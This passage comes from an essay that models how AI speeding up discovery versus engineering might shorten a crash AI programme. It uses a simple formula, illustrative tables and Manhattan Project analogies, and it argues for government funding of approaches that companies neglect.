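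METR's figure is still a poor measure of how much faster AI researchers make discoveries. Models can improve at well-defined tasks because developers find new ideas, but also because they write code faster, fix more faults and run known methods better. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the figure reflects faster discovery and how much reflects faster engineering.

### Adding faster discovery to the model

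The model needs one more term to allow for AI that speeds up discovery. Let j be the factor by which discovery goes faster. The total time is then

T = D/j + E/k.

As before, D and E are the years of discovery and engineering, and k is the factor by which engineering speeds up. The table shows three cases with E = 10. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI. The middle column, with k = 2, is closest to what Berg and Ho's estimate implies.

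| Case | No crisis (k = 1) | Modest speed-up (k = 2) | Large speed-up (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideas missing (D = 0) | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Ideas missing, discovery at the ordinary pace (D = 20, j = 1) | 30 years | 25 years | 22 years |
| Ideas missing, discovery five times as fast (D = 20, j = 5) | 14 years | 9 years | 6 years |

If ideas are missing and AI does not help find them, the programme takes 22 years even with the large speed-up. If AI makes discovery five times as fast, it takes six years, about as long as it took to get from the discovery of fission to the bomb.

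The crisis accounts for little of that last result. Better AI alone would cut the time from 30 years to 14, and companies are already trying to build it for their own reasons. With k = 5, the crisis saves eight years in every row, and it would save more only if it also raised j, for example by giving researchers many more chips for experiments.

A fivefold speed-up of everything is a strong assumption, because AI may not be able to speed up some of the missing research. Suppose that AI makes three-quarters of it five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The twenty years of discovery then take 15/5 + 5 = 8 years, and with k = 5 the total is ten years instead of six. Five of those ten years are spent on the quarter of the research that AI could not speed up.

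The value of j would also rise gradually. The Genesis Mission, for example, aims to double scientific productivity in a decade. If productivity grew steadily at that rate, and discoveries came faster in proportion, twenty years' worth of discovery would take about twelve and a half years. That would be a great achievement for science, but too slow for most crises.

D and j may also be connected. If the missing ability is original research, as Hassabis thinks, then current AI is worst at the work needed to supply it, so D could be large and j close to 1 for the same reason. The connection is weaker if the missing ability is something else. For example, an AI that forgets what it learned last month could still help people find out how to make it remember.

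A high j also helps less when researchers are asking the wrong question. If Fermi's team had run its uranium experiments five times as fast in 1934, it would have collected five times as much data and misinterpreted it in the same way. An AI that read all the results might have taken Noddack's suggestion more seriously than most physicists did, but nobody has yet tested whether AI is good at noticing that a whole field has misunderstood its data.

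### Paying for neglected ideas

A government that suspected AI still needed new ideas could fund approaches that companies neglect while their current methods still bring returns. It could pay for large tests of continual learning or world models now, in case they prove necessary, just as the Army funded both the uranium and plutonium routes to the atomic bomb.

This would be affordable. The Manhattan Project spent 4% of its budget on general research and development, and the same share of $244 billion a year would be nearly $10 billion. Under the commission's recommendation, the money would go mainly to leading companies, while in Aschenbrenner's project most of it would go into one enormous cluster of chips. Either plan could include this kind of research, but neither makes it a priority.

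Some of these tests would also have to start before an emergency. A test of learning over a year takes a year to produce its first result, however many chips a government buys.
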